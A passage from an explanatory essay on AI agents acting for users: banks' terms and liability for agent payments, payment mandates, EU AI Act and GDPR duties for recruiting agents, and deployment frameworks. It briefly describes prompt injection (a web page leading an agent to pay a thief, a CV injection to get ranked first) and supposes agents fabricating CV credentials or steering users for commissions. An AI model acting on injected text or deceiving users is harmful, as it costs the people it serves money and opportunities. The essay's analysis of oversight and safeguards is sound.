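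Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its user agreement in November, which cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, even when it contradicts the customer's instructions. Citi applies the same rule if the login details leak from the agent to somebody else. The customer has to monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent had authority.

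Under an earlier version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, the bank already treated any access with valid login codes as authorised, whoever was using them. The new section makes it harder to argue that an agent's mistake should be treated differently. But Citi makes an exception for what the law requires when an agent makes an error or exceeds its authority, and the section does not apply to Citi's own AI tools.

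Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. In its summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank says it "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. But according to the National Law Review, the agreement itself treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised and disclaims any duty to monitor the agent.

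The Swedish report *Bankerna*, from Realtid, explains that customers also have to withdraw an agent's permission in time and keep proof to show the bank if it asks. They remain responsible until they tell the bank. Wells Fargo says this is because customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't always see the change. It is fair for a bank to want notice, but proof may not help a customer whose agent ignores an order to stop. Changing the password is safer, because the agent's copy then no longer works.

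Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers were responsible for transactions by anyone they appointed to use their account, including ones they "did not want or intend". However, they could give that person a separate login that only allowed viewing. A customer who gives an agent their own password accepts much the same responsibility but can't limit what the agent can do.

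### Read-only access and separate funds

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, argued that banks should support agents that act for their users. In his fuller statement, quoted in The Blaze (2026), he called read-only access a sensible interim step and said full access with a customer's password "should be approached carefully".

An agent with read-only access could tell a customer that she spent $412 at restaurants last month, but it couldn't pay a restaurant. Even a successful prompt injection couldn't make it move money through that connection. Permission is also simpler to withdraw. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* (2024), customers can end data sharing by telling the bank which company and accounts to disconnect, so the bank knows when the permission ended.

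Such connections are becoming more common. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google and Anthropic have both introduced read-only tools for personal finances. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI applications to other systems. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains that the permissions Schwab sets, not the protocol itself, would make a connection read-only.

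Read-only access does little to protect privacy, though. A year of transactions can reveal a customer's doctor, religion and debts, and an agent that can also send email could pass that information on. A read-only agent also can't do many of the chores people want to hand over, such as paying a bill.

A separate account lets an agent make payments while limiting how much the customer can lose. Kiplinger relays advice to set up a dedicated checking account with a limited balance for the agent. Robinhood, an investment company, already offers accounts designed for agents. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, these accounts keep the agent's funds apart from the customer's other money, set limits and include a way to shut the agent off, but the customer still bears the risk.

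If a customer puts $200 in such an account, an agent can lose at most $200, as long as the account has no overdraft and isn't automatically refilled from savings. This kind of account works much better for groceries than for mortgage payments, which would require a large balance.

### When US law treats a payment as unauthorised

Suppose Daniel, who lives in Ohio, asks his agent to buy a $45 ink cartridge. It buys a $450 printer instead and pays from his checking account with the bank login he gave it.

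The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it, limit how much consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. For example, a customer whose login is stolen can lose no more than $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

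However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, such as a card or login, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary on the rule, this is true even when the person does more than the consumer allowed. If Daniel had lent his debit card to his brother to buy the cartridge and his brother had bought the printer, Daniel would bear the loss.

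An AI agent is not a "person" under Regulation E because it is neither a human being nor an organisation, but this probably doesn't help Daniel. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can argue that Daniel started the transfer. If the company running the agent counts as the person who did, Daniel gave that company his login. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* also concludes that banks would treat such a payment as voluntary. A court could still read the rule differently, since its drafters did not have AI agents in mind.

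Daniel would have a much stronger claim if a thief stole his login from the company running the agent and used it to empty his account. He never gave the thief access, and the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person making it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. Citi's clause on leaked login details suggests otherwise, but a bank cannot use a contract to take away rights that the Act gives consumers.

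Prompt injection is harder to classify. If a malicious web page causes the agent to pay a thief, the thief never has Daniel's login, and the payment comes from an agent he gave access to. The bank could rely on the exception, but Daniel could argue that he never gave the thief any authority.

A firm has less protection than a consumer because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Citi also requires its business customers to accept responsibility when employees or third parties use their login without permission. A café owner who lets an agent pay suppliers may therefore be worse off after a theft than Daniel would be, even if the owner has no more expertise than he does.

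### Recovering the cost of a mistaken purchase

Daniel can also try to undo the purchase itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, recognises contracts made by software even when no person reviewed them. He therefore can't undo the purchase just by showing that he never saw the order.

The same Act lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system cancel the transaction if that system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must notify the other party promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from what they received. The rule would apply if Daniel had typed 11 instead of 1 in an online shop with no confirmation page.

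The Act's rule on errors probably does not cover the printer, because it refers to an error "made by the individual" and Daniel's own agent made this one. He could argue that if the agent's purchase counts as his, its error should too. Even then, he would lose if the shop had shown a confirmation page and the agent had clicked through it. The Act leaves other errors to the general law of mistake, but suing over a $450 printer would rarely be worth the expense.

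US federal law gives consumers no general right to return something they bought online, so whether a user can return the printer depends largely on the seller's policy and state law. In the UK, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent chose the item. The exceptions include personalised goods and hotel bookings for specific dates, so a user whose agent books a hotel for the wrong weekend may have no right to a refund.

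Under the CMA's guidance, businesses are responsible for the agents they use. This helps a customer when a shop's agent misleads them, but it does not make the shop responsible when the customer's own agent orders the wrong thing.

Card companies can choose to offer more protection than the law requires. Kiplinger reports that American Express is currently the only credit card provider to offer protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Before relying on this, a cardholder should check which agents and errors it covers. Sacks gives American Express as an example of a company with an authorised connection in Muse, and users can limit or revoke that connection.

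A company that promises to cover agents' mistakes has a reason to prevent them. The banks' terms leave most of the loss with customers, who usually can't test an agent or change how it works. But banks didn't choose these agents, and it would be unfair to make them insure software they had advised customers not to use. The company that makes an agent is often in the best position to prevent its mistakes, so there is a good case for making that company bear more of the loss.

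### How a payment mandate works

A payment mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy. Google announced one system for creating them, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In its original design, a user who won't be present for the purchase can sign an "intent mandate" in advance. Daniel's purchase might go like this:

1. The agent turns his request into a mandate for one cartridge of a particular model, costing at most $50, from a named shop, by Friday.
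2. Daniel reads the mandate and signs it with a cryptographic key on his phone. Anyone who later changes the terms will invalidate the signature.
3. The agent finds the cartridge and gives the shop the mandate. The shop signs a record of the item and the price.
4. The payment company receives a record showing that an agent is making the purchase and whether Daniel is present. It can then approve or refuse the payment.

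A $450 printer breaks the limits on both item and price. The mandate can reliably stop the purchase only if the shop or the payment company, rather than the agent, checks the order against it. The signed records provide much of what the payment service lacked in Surapani and colleagues' flight example.

Mandates have weaknesses too. If Daniel signs one for "printer supplies up to $500", it may allow almost any mistake he was worried about. The price limit won't stop the agent from buying a $45 cartridge that doesn't fit. A mandate also doesn't determine who pays for an error, although it gives Daniel better evidence of what he allowed. With a mandate, he also doesn't have to give the agent his bank password, which would let it use the whole account.

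### How a company card compares

Firms have long dealt with a similar problem when employees spend the firm's money. A company card can limit the size of each purchase and work only with certain kinds of seller, and a manager may have to approve anything above a set amount. Someone in accounts then reconciles the spending by matching each charge to an order and a receipt.

| Feature | Payment mandate | Company card |
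|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Usually for one task | For each purchase or month |
| Sellers | Can name a particular shop | Often restricts the type of seller |
| Expiry | When the task should be finished | When the card expires or the firm cancels it |
| Record | The signed instruction and order | The statement, orders and receipts |
| Later check | The user, if they look | Accounts staff |

Reconciliation can catch mistakes that a spending limit allows. Suppose an office agent orders the same $300 box of toner twice on a card with a $500 limit per purchase. Both charges go through, but at the end of the month an accountant finds the duplicate and returns the unopened box. At home, a duplicate charge may go unnoticed unless the user reads the statement, which is a good reason to turn on payment alerts.

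A firm could use both methods by giving its agent a mandate for each order and keeping its usual checks. The person who reconciles the charges should compare them with the original order and the supplier's receipt, not with the agent's summary.

### Refunds and time saved

Agents can also get money back for their users. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes Megan Roszak, a business founder and mother of twins in San Francisco, who uses an agent called Fo to return online purchases. She recovered $250 from the kind of returns she used to give up on. The agent also booked an appointment with her electric company, which she says saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes.

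Another user, Kevin Newman, says Fo found gift cards and unclaimed funds, including $60 from a legal settlement. He estimates that it saved him about 2,800 hours, partly by finding advertising leads for his small business. That is about 70 forty-hour weeks, so he probably would not have done all that work himself.

These are anecdotes about satisfied users, and they don't show what an average user gains. Fo's maker also has people on call to finish jobs the agent can't, so they deserve some of the credit. But the $250 is a real benefit, and letting an agent return a purchase puts much less at risk than giving it control of a bank account.

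Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, estimates that routine chores such as dealing with customer service and cancelling subscriptions cost Americans $165 billion a year, or a little under $500 per person. This total includes wasted time as well as fees and other charges, so it depends on the value placed on an hour of someone's time. Agents could save people much less than the total. An agent that waits on hold for a customer saves her time, but she may still have to pay the fee.

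Some of the gains may go to the agents' makers. Groundwork's chief executive, Lindsay Owens, warns that they could earn commissions by steering users towards certain products. If an agent saves a user 20 minutes but chooses an insurance policy that costs $100 more than a similar one, the user has probably lost out.

### Why companies block agents

The banks' security argument is strong when an agent uses a customer's password. The National Law Review explains that such an agent looks identical to the customer in the bank's systems and has the same permissions. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told investors that outside agents were too risky for clients and for the bank. IBTimes UK reports that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human involved when money leaves an account.

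Agents could also cost banks money. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that they could move savings from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% interest to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans, so borrowers might eventually pay more, but customers would have good reason to want such an agent.

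Some companies have mixed reasons for blocking agents. Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said that the firm blocks them because it wants "control over authentication and the experience", though it does not have to block many, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*. Control over authentication is about security, but control over the experience may also keep customers using Schwab's own services.

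Read-only access stops an agent from sending money to a thief, but it also stops one from moving savings to a better account, so it serves a bank's interest in keeping deposits as well as its interest in security. A bank concerned only with security could let an agent propose a transfer to another account in the customer's name, then ask the customer to approve it in the bank's own app. Thieves open accounts in other people's names, so the bank might also delay and limit these transfers. A bank that refused even this would need to explain what further risk it was preventing.

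Banks are not opposed to agents in general. Citi's *Agentic Commerce* describes a future in which agents start a meaningful share of consumer purchases. Citi may want to wait for safer ways to pay, which would fit its warning to customers about sharing passwords.

The commercial motive is easier to see in retail. The Blaze reports that Amazon and the department store Kohl's block outside agents, and that Amazon directs shoppers to its own Alexa-powered assistant. United Airlines has blocked unauthorised agents from booking flights. Neale Mahoney, a Stanford economist who helped write Groundwork's report, told CBS News that companies block agents because agents make it harder to increase revenue. This may well be true of a shop that profits from forgotten refunds, but companies can have other reasons. An airline might reasonably worry about agents that reserve seats nobody intends to buy.

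### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon also went to court, suing Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping agent in its Comet browser, which could log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's activity as ordinary browsing and of creating security risks for customers. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as the user, and that Amazon wanted shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements.

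In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction barring the Comet agent from password-protected parts of its site. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had its users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Both decisions were interim, so neither settled whether a customer's permission is enough.

If Amazon's view prevails, a website could block even a careful agent with a small budget and a signed mandate. That would help sites stop agents that endanger other customers, but also let them shut out agents that find better prices elsewhere. If Perplexity's view prevails, users will have more choice, and websites will need other ways to deal with harmful agents, such as requiring agents to identify themselves and limiting how many orders each can place.

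## Recruiters' agents and job-seekers' agents under EU law

US payment rules protect consumers but leave firms to rely largely on their contracts. The EU's AI Act also treats the two differently, putting duties on organisations that use certain AI systems but exempting people who use AI in their private lives. Hiring is a good case for comparing their positions because the recruiter and the job-seeker can each use an agent.

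A hypothetical logistics company in Lisbon advertises for a warehouse manager and gets 600 applications. Its agent ranks the applicants, emails rejections to 500, invites 20 to interviews and keeps 80 in reserve. Ana, a hypothetical job-seeker, has a personal agent that searches job sites, rewrites her CV for each vacancy and submits the applications. Both agents could run on the same model.

### Why recruitment counts as high-risk

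Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a recruiter's or job-seeker's agent is high-risk depends on what it is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is high-risk however its maker describes the technology. An agent of the same design that summarises meeting notes only has to meet the Act's transparency rules.

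According to the Act's preamble, recruitment systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it ranked applicants lower if their CVs mentioned women's activities. The tool reflected Amazon's past hiring, though nobody had designed it to discriminate. Gardhouse et al. think agents may make this problem worse, because an agent that runs a whole recruitment process can also choose how to check people's credentials.

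Many firms may give the task to a general-purpose agent they already have. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission treats such an agent as high-risk unless its provider, the company that puts it on the market, excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

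If the provider has properly excluded recruitment and the logistics company uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the company legally becomes the provider and takes on the design duties too. Even a small firm could take on these duties by typing a single instruction to the agent, and the original provider may then have no duty to help the firm comply.

### Oversight by design and in use

Article 14 of the Act governs the design of high-risk systems, so it binds the provider. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override a result and stop the system in a safe state. An unofficial guide, *EU AI Act human oversight*, notes that the design must also help this person stay aware of the tendency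 to rely too much on the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* says that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

A recruiting agent designed this way might show the reasons for each applicant's rank and hold rejections in a queue before sending them. The Act does not require a person to approve every rejection. Nannini and colleagues explain that the type of oversight depends on how much risk remains after other safeguards.

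Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is the logistics company. The table applies the article's main duties to the company's agent, using the official text in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Duty | For the logistics company |
|---|---|
| Competent oversight | The recruiter in charge has the training, authority and support to overrule the agent |
| Suitable input data | Any data the company controls is relevant and sufficiently representative |
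| Monitoring | Someone watches for signs of trouble, such as a shortlist with nobody over 50 |
| Reporting and suspension | If the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, the company tells the provider and the authority, and stops using it |
| Logs | The company keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Informing people | Applicants learn that the company is using the system on them, and employees and their representatives learn before it is used at work |

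The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. If a company keeps them no longer than that, an applicant it rejected in March may find in October that the evidence is gone. The Act also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty doesn't cover private employers' recruitment systems.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Companies were due to start complying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a major reason for the delay was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

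### Data-protection duties that already apply

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so the logistics company has to think about oversight before December 2027. It needs a lawful basis for processing the applications, has to tell applicants what it does with their data, and must not collect more than it needs. If the agent systematically profiles people, the company must assess the risks to them first.

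Nannini and colleagues describe guidance on agents that Spain's data-protection authority published in February 2026. The guidance confirms that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains responsible for the agent's use of personal data, however independently the agent works. The authority also wants an agent's memory kept separate for different purposes and users, with strict time limits. For example, the recruiting agent should not mark Ana down because of something stored from her application to another department three years ago.

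The Spanish authority also advises against running an agent without human oversight if it meets three conditions, which are roughly the ones that make browser agents dangerous. The recruiting agent meets all three, and an applicant could hide a prompt injection in a CV to get ranked first.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. EU data-protection regulators accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to automate the first sift. Applicants must still be able to get a person to intervene, put their own case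 and contest the decision.

The logistics company would find it harder to show that it needs full automation for 600 applications. Reading the 500 rejected ones at three minutes each would take 25 hours, which is tedious but possible. The recruiter could instead click "approve all", but the regulators' guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and Anthropic's trial with Claude Code suggests that approval easily becomes one.

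Article 22 may still apply even if a recruiter sends the rejections herself. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, the agent's ranking might count as the decision if the recruiter nearly always follows it.

A quicker check would be to read a random sample of 50 rejected applications, which would take two and a half hours. If the agent had wrongly rejected one applicant in ten, the chance that all 50 rejections were correct would be less than 1%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a systematic fault, but it leaves the other 450 applicants without a human decision.

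### What the law leaves to the job-seeker

Ana decides what her agent does, but the Act does not count her as a deployer because its definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity". The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is "purely" personal and non-professional. So Ana doesn't have to keep logs or arrange competent oversight. Her agent is probably not high-risk anyway, since it selects vacancies rather than people.

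The GDPR has a similar exemption for "purely personal or household" activities, but a person can lose it by affecting people outside the home. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a man's home security camera because it also filmed the street. Ana can probably let her agent keep a private list of recruiters' names and email addresses. If it published that list with comments on which recruiters were rude, she would probably have to comply with the GDPR. The exemption covers job hunting less clearly than planning a holiday, because under the preamble an exempt activity must have no connection to a professional or commercial one. Looking for a job is not yet practising a profession, so the exemption probably applies.

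Neither exemption covers the company that provides Ana's agent. It must comply with the GDPR when it processes her data, and the AI Act prohibits it from offering an agent that harmfully manipulates her or exploits her vulnerabilities. The Act also requires it to design the agent so that people who interact with it are told that it is AI. Nannini and colleagues argue that this protection extends to people who receive an agent's emails. If so, a recruiter writing to Ana's agent should be told that it is AI, which Muse never told the buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard.

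However, the provider may have no general duty to make the agent safe. Nannini and colleagues think that EU product-safety law probably doesn't cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act covers much of that software, but its rules concern security against attacks, not harm from normal use. Suppose Ana's agent invents a forklift licence for her CV, and an employer finds out and refuses to consider her again. New product-liability rules that take effect in December 2026 cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not a missed job. Ana might have a claim under her contract with the provider, but it would be hard to prove what the job was worth to her.

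Exempting each user also does nothing about their combined effect. If 1,000 job-seekers each have an agent that sends 200 applications, employers will receive 200,000 applications and have a stronger reason to let their own agents reject applicants.

### The same agent in a freelancer's hands

Suppose Ana gives up on finding a job and becomes a freelance translator. She uses the same agent to find publishers and send them her CV. The agent's work has hardly changed, but her use of it is now professional.

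| What Ana uses the agent for | Is she a deployer under the AI Act? | Is the use high-risk? | Does the GDPR apply to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a job | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Finding clients | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Choosing another translator to help her | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Using an agent to find clients makes her a deployer, but Article 26 adds little because it covers only high-risk systems. Data-protection law affects her more. She now needs a lawful basis for keeping publishers' contact details, and she may have to tell the people concerned that she has them. National rules on unsolicited marketing emails may apply too.

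If she gets too much work and has the agent rank other translators, she is selecting people, so from December 2027 she may have the same duties as the logistics company. Few freelancers would expect it, but she could also become the agent's provider if the original provider had excluded this use.

The boundary is harder to apply if Ana looks for a job and for clients on the same afternoon, using one inbox and one agent memory, because her use is no longer "purely" personal. She could keep a separate profile for each search, which would also stop the agent from telling a possible employer about her clients. But the law's distinction doesn't match the risk to others very well, since a misleading email does a publisher the same harm whether Ana wants a salary or a fee. The better argument for the personal exemption is that most people couldn't carry out a deployer's duties, which is also true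 of many freelancers.

### Whether the Act suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes more control over agents than people can have in practice. An overseer can't easily follow an agent that works faster than a person can read and hands tasks to other agents. Automatic shutdown works only if someone has predicted which events should trigger it. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist.

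The logistics company's agent could send all 500 rejections in two minutes. If it had misread one of the job's requirements, the recruiter could write to everyone again the next day, but by then the best applicant might have accepted another job.

Gardhouse and colleagues also claim that providers must design oversight measures but deployers need not implement them. This seems too strong. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and lets them choose how to go about "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes little sense if deployers can ignore the measures. Still, it would be better if the Act stated the duty directly.

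Another objection is that human oversight may be unfair to the overseer. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A recruiter with one afternoon to check 500 rejections is in that position, because her approval makes it look as if she decided each case. Article 26 helps a little by requiring the company to give her authority and support. The company could hardly claim to have done so if she had no time to read the applications and no power to delay the emails.

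Nannini and colleagues propose requiring confirmation before an irreversible action if the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. The software would pause only the steps that depend on that action, so the agent could arrange interviews before anyone had confirmed the rejections. Oversight could also vary from case to case. An applicant just below the cut-off might get a careful human review, while one without a legally required licence might need only a quick check. The system would record who made each decision, what they had been told and why they decided as they did. This record would also help protect the recruiter from unfair blame.

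There is also a good case that the Act's existing duties are enough. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of an AI system already covers agents and that Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's autonomy. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways its provider can't trace. Because the amendment delayed those requirements, this conclusion will matter in practice from December 2027. On this view, the law already keeps agents that nobody can oversee properly off the market, so it doesn't need to be rewritten for them. But Nannini and colleagues consider the current framework incomplete and want more guidance and standards, especially for agents that delegate to other agents or find new tools while running.

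The case for the existing duties is fairly persuasive in recruitment, because the company loses little by slowing its agent down. Holding rejections until the next morning would give the recruiter time to check a sample and hardly inconvenience the applicants. The case is weaker for agents that are useful only if they act within seconds, such as one that responds to faults in a power network.

National authorities will mostly be responsible for enforcing these duties for recruitment systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, although a rejected applicant can complain to a national authority or sue under other laws, such as the GDPR. They want regulators to have continuing information about how agents behave in use, and more staff with technical expertise. The Commission's AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, while the experts who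 led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wanted 200 people working on the Act. Many countries were still deciding how to staff their national authorities when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote.

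## Tests for deciding whether to deploy an agent

A firm can meet all its legal duties and still deploy an agent that loses money or harms people. Several groups have proposed ways to decide whether to deploy an agent, but most list what the deployer should examine, write down and approve, and leave the deployer to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A simple calculation can help with that judgement, though it misses some of the most serious risks.

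A hypothetical property company wants an agent to pay the utility bills for its 300 rented flats, about 600 a month, and a household wants the same agent to pay its own four bills.

### A written authorisation for each agent

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends that organisations first ask whether they need an agent. An agent is probably suitable for a task if someone can define success without specifying every step. Paying a fixed monthly water charge doesn't meet that test, because a direct debit can do it. Handling bills from thirty suppliers, which come in different formats and sometimes contain errors, is a better candidate.

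If the company goes ahead, it writes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile records what the company allows the agent to do in one workflow, whereas technical documents describe what the agent is able to do. If the same agent also answers tenants' questions, that workflow needs a second profile. Each profile has seven sections.

| Section | What it records | For the bill-paying agent |
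|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's job, its limits and a named owner | It pays utility bills but not builders' invoices, and the office manager is responsible for it |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, types of data and countries involved | It uses one inbox and one bank account, and some bills show tenants' names |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do, may do on conditions, and must never do | It may read any bill, needs approval to pay more than $500, and must not change a supplier's bank details |
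| D. Controls and enforcement | How the software enforces those limits | The bank refuses payments from the agent's login to new payees |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests it must pass before release and before it gains more authority | It processes 500 old bills, including some forged ones |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does, what goes wrong and what changes | The company records every payment and every change of model |
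| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent and when they must review it | The office manager and a risk manager sign, and review it every six months |

The company completes the profile in three phases. It first decides what the agent may do and designs the controls and tests. It then builds the controls, runs the tests, switches on monitoring and collects the signatures. Once the agent is working, the company keeps the profile up to date and reviews it after any important change. It can't move to the next phase until the relevant sections are complete.

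The link between sections C and D is probably the most useful part. Every limit on the agent's authority needs a technical control to enforce it, and a critical limit can't depend solely on supervision by another AI system. A company that had only told its agent not to pay new suppliers would discover, when it filled in section D, that it had no technical control to enforce that limit.

However, the company has to choose the threshold in section E according to its own view of the risk, so it could complete every section of the profile and still accept an agent that gets one bill in ten wrong. The World Economic Forum also wants organisations to document the expected benefit before they commit, so they can weigh it against the cost of oversight, but the profile has no separate section for that estimate.

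The Forum wrote the playbook with Capgemini, a consulting firm, drawing on workshops and interviews. The contributors include academics and staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies that sell AI. The playbook reports no trial of the profile and describes faster deployment and lower risk as intended outcomes.

A household that wants an agent to pay four bills is unlikely to complete seven sections, but it would still find section C useful. In five minutes, a user could list what the agent may do, what it must ask about and what it must never do, then check which of those limits the bank or the app can enforce.

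### Singapore's risk factors

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more help with judging how risky a task is. It came out on 22 January, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry (MDDI). IMDA expanded the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

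The first of the framework's four parts is about assessing and limiting risk. IMDA separates factors that make an error more harmful from those that make one more likely.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Summarising internal meetings | Making financial transactions | Harm |
| Data | Public information | Customers' personal data | Harm |
| Range of actions | Reading a database | Changing it | Harm |
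| Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation | Harm |
| Outside systems | Only internal tools | The open web and other firms' services | Harm and likelihood |
| Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step | Likelihood |
| Task complexity | Listing action points from a meeting | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy | Likelihood |
| Supplier | Built in-house, with full visibility | Run by a vendor that discloses little | Likelihood |
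| System complexity | One agent working in a fixed order | Several agents making decisions together | Likelihood |

The bill-paying agent has a fairly simple task, but it moves money and reads documents from outside the company. The company could make errors less likely by giving the agent a fixed procedure, and reduce the harm they cause by restricting whom it can pay. IMDA calls the risk that remains "residual risk", and the company has to decide whether it can tolerate that risk.

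The second part of the framework is about human accountability. IMDA wants human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and wherever users have set limits. It suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since very few refusals or very quick decisions may mean that nobody is really checking. The third part covers technical controls, testing and gradual release. Under the fourth, organisations should tell users what the agent can do and make sure that staff keep the skills to do the work themselves.

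Dayos, a company that builds agents for office work, asked three questions about every type of request to its IT help desk: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on the answers, it lets its agent handle about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says that replacing its old help-desk software this way saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

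Dayos may be wrong to put password resets and access requests in its first tier, where it treats them as fully reversible and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. If the agent gives an impostor access to an employee's account, revoking that access two weeks later won't recover the files the impostor has copied. IMDA's factors would help only if Dayos applied them to what someone could do with the access, as well as to the reset itself.

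Companies supplied many of the framework's examples, and several of those companies sell the systems they describe. The examples show that firms can follow the advice, but not that firms that follow it have fewer losses, because there is no comparison group.

### Autonomy earned through reliability

A consensus report from an international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 proposes that deployers relax approval requirements, and so give an agent more autonomy, only after it has demonstrated that it is reliable. The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and universities.

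*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) divides a similar progression into four stages. In the first, the agent only advises and a person decides. In the second, people and the agent plan and carry out the work together. In the third, the agent does limited tasks alone under human review. In the fourth, it works more independently within limits that the organisation enforces and audits. The property company's agent might begin by telling a clerk which bills look wrong and end by paying most bills without involving a clerk.

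Nobody has shown that this approach works better than the alternatives. The Singapore report bases it largely on published guidance and developers' own accounts of their practices, and lists how oversight changes in real use as a question for further research. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their framework with an email agent but say the example is not an empirical evaluation.

The principle does not specify how much reliability is enough, and neither does the graduated autonomy that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. A hundred correct payments might justify letting an agent pay small bills, but they are little reassurance if one mistake could cost a family its savings.

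### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think certain agents should not be built, however good their record. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They rank systems by how much the model decides, and the highest level is a fully autonomous agent, which can write and run new code beyond the limits people have set.

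The paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. If a machine had been able to respond by itself, there might have been no time to check. The paper argues from earlier research and examples, so it doesn't measure how much risk each step towards autonomy adds.

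One reply is that few business agents are fully autonomous in this sense. The property company could accept the whole argument and still use an agent that can only pay existing suppliers. Even so, if risk grows with autonomy, the company has a reason to give its agent no more freedom than the task requires.

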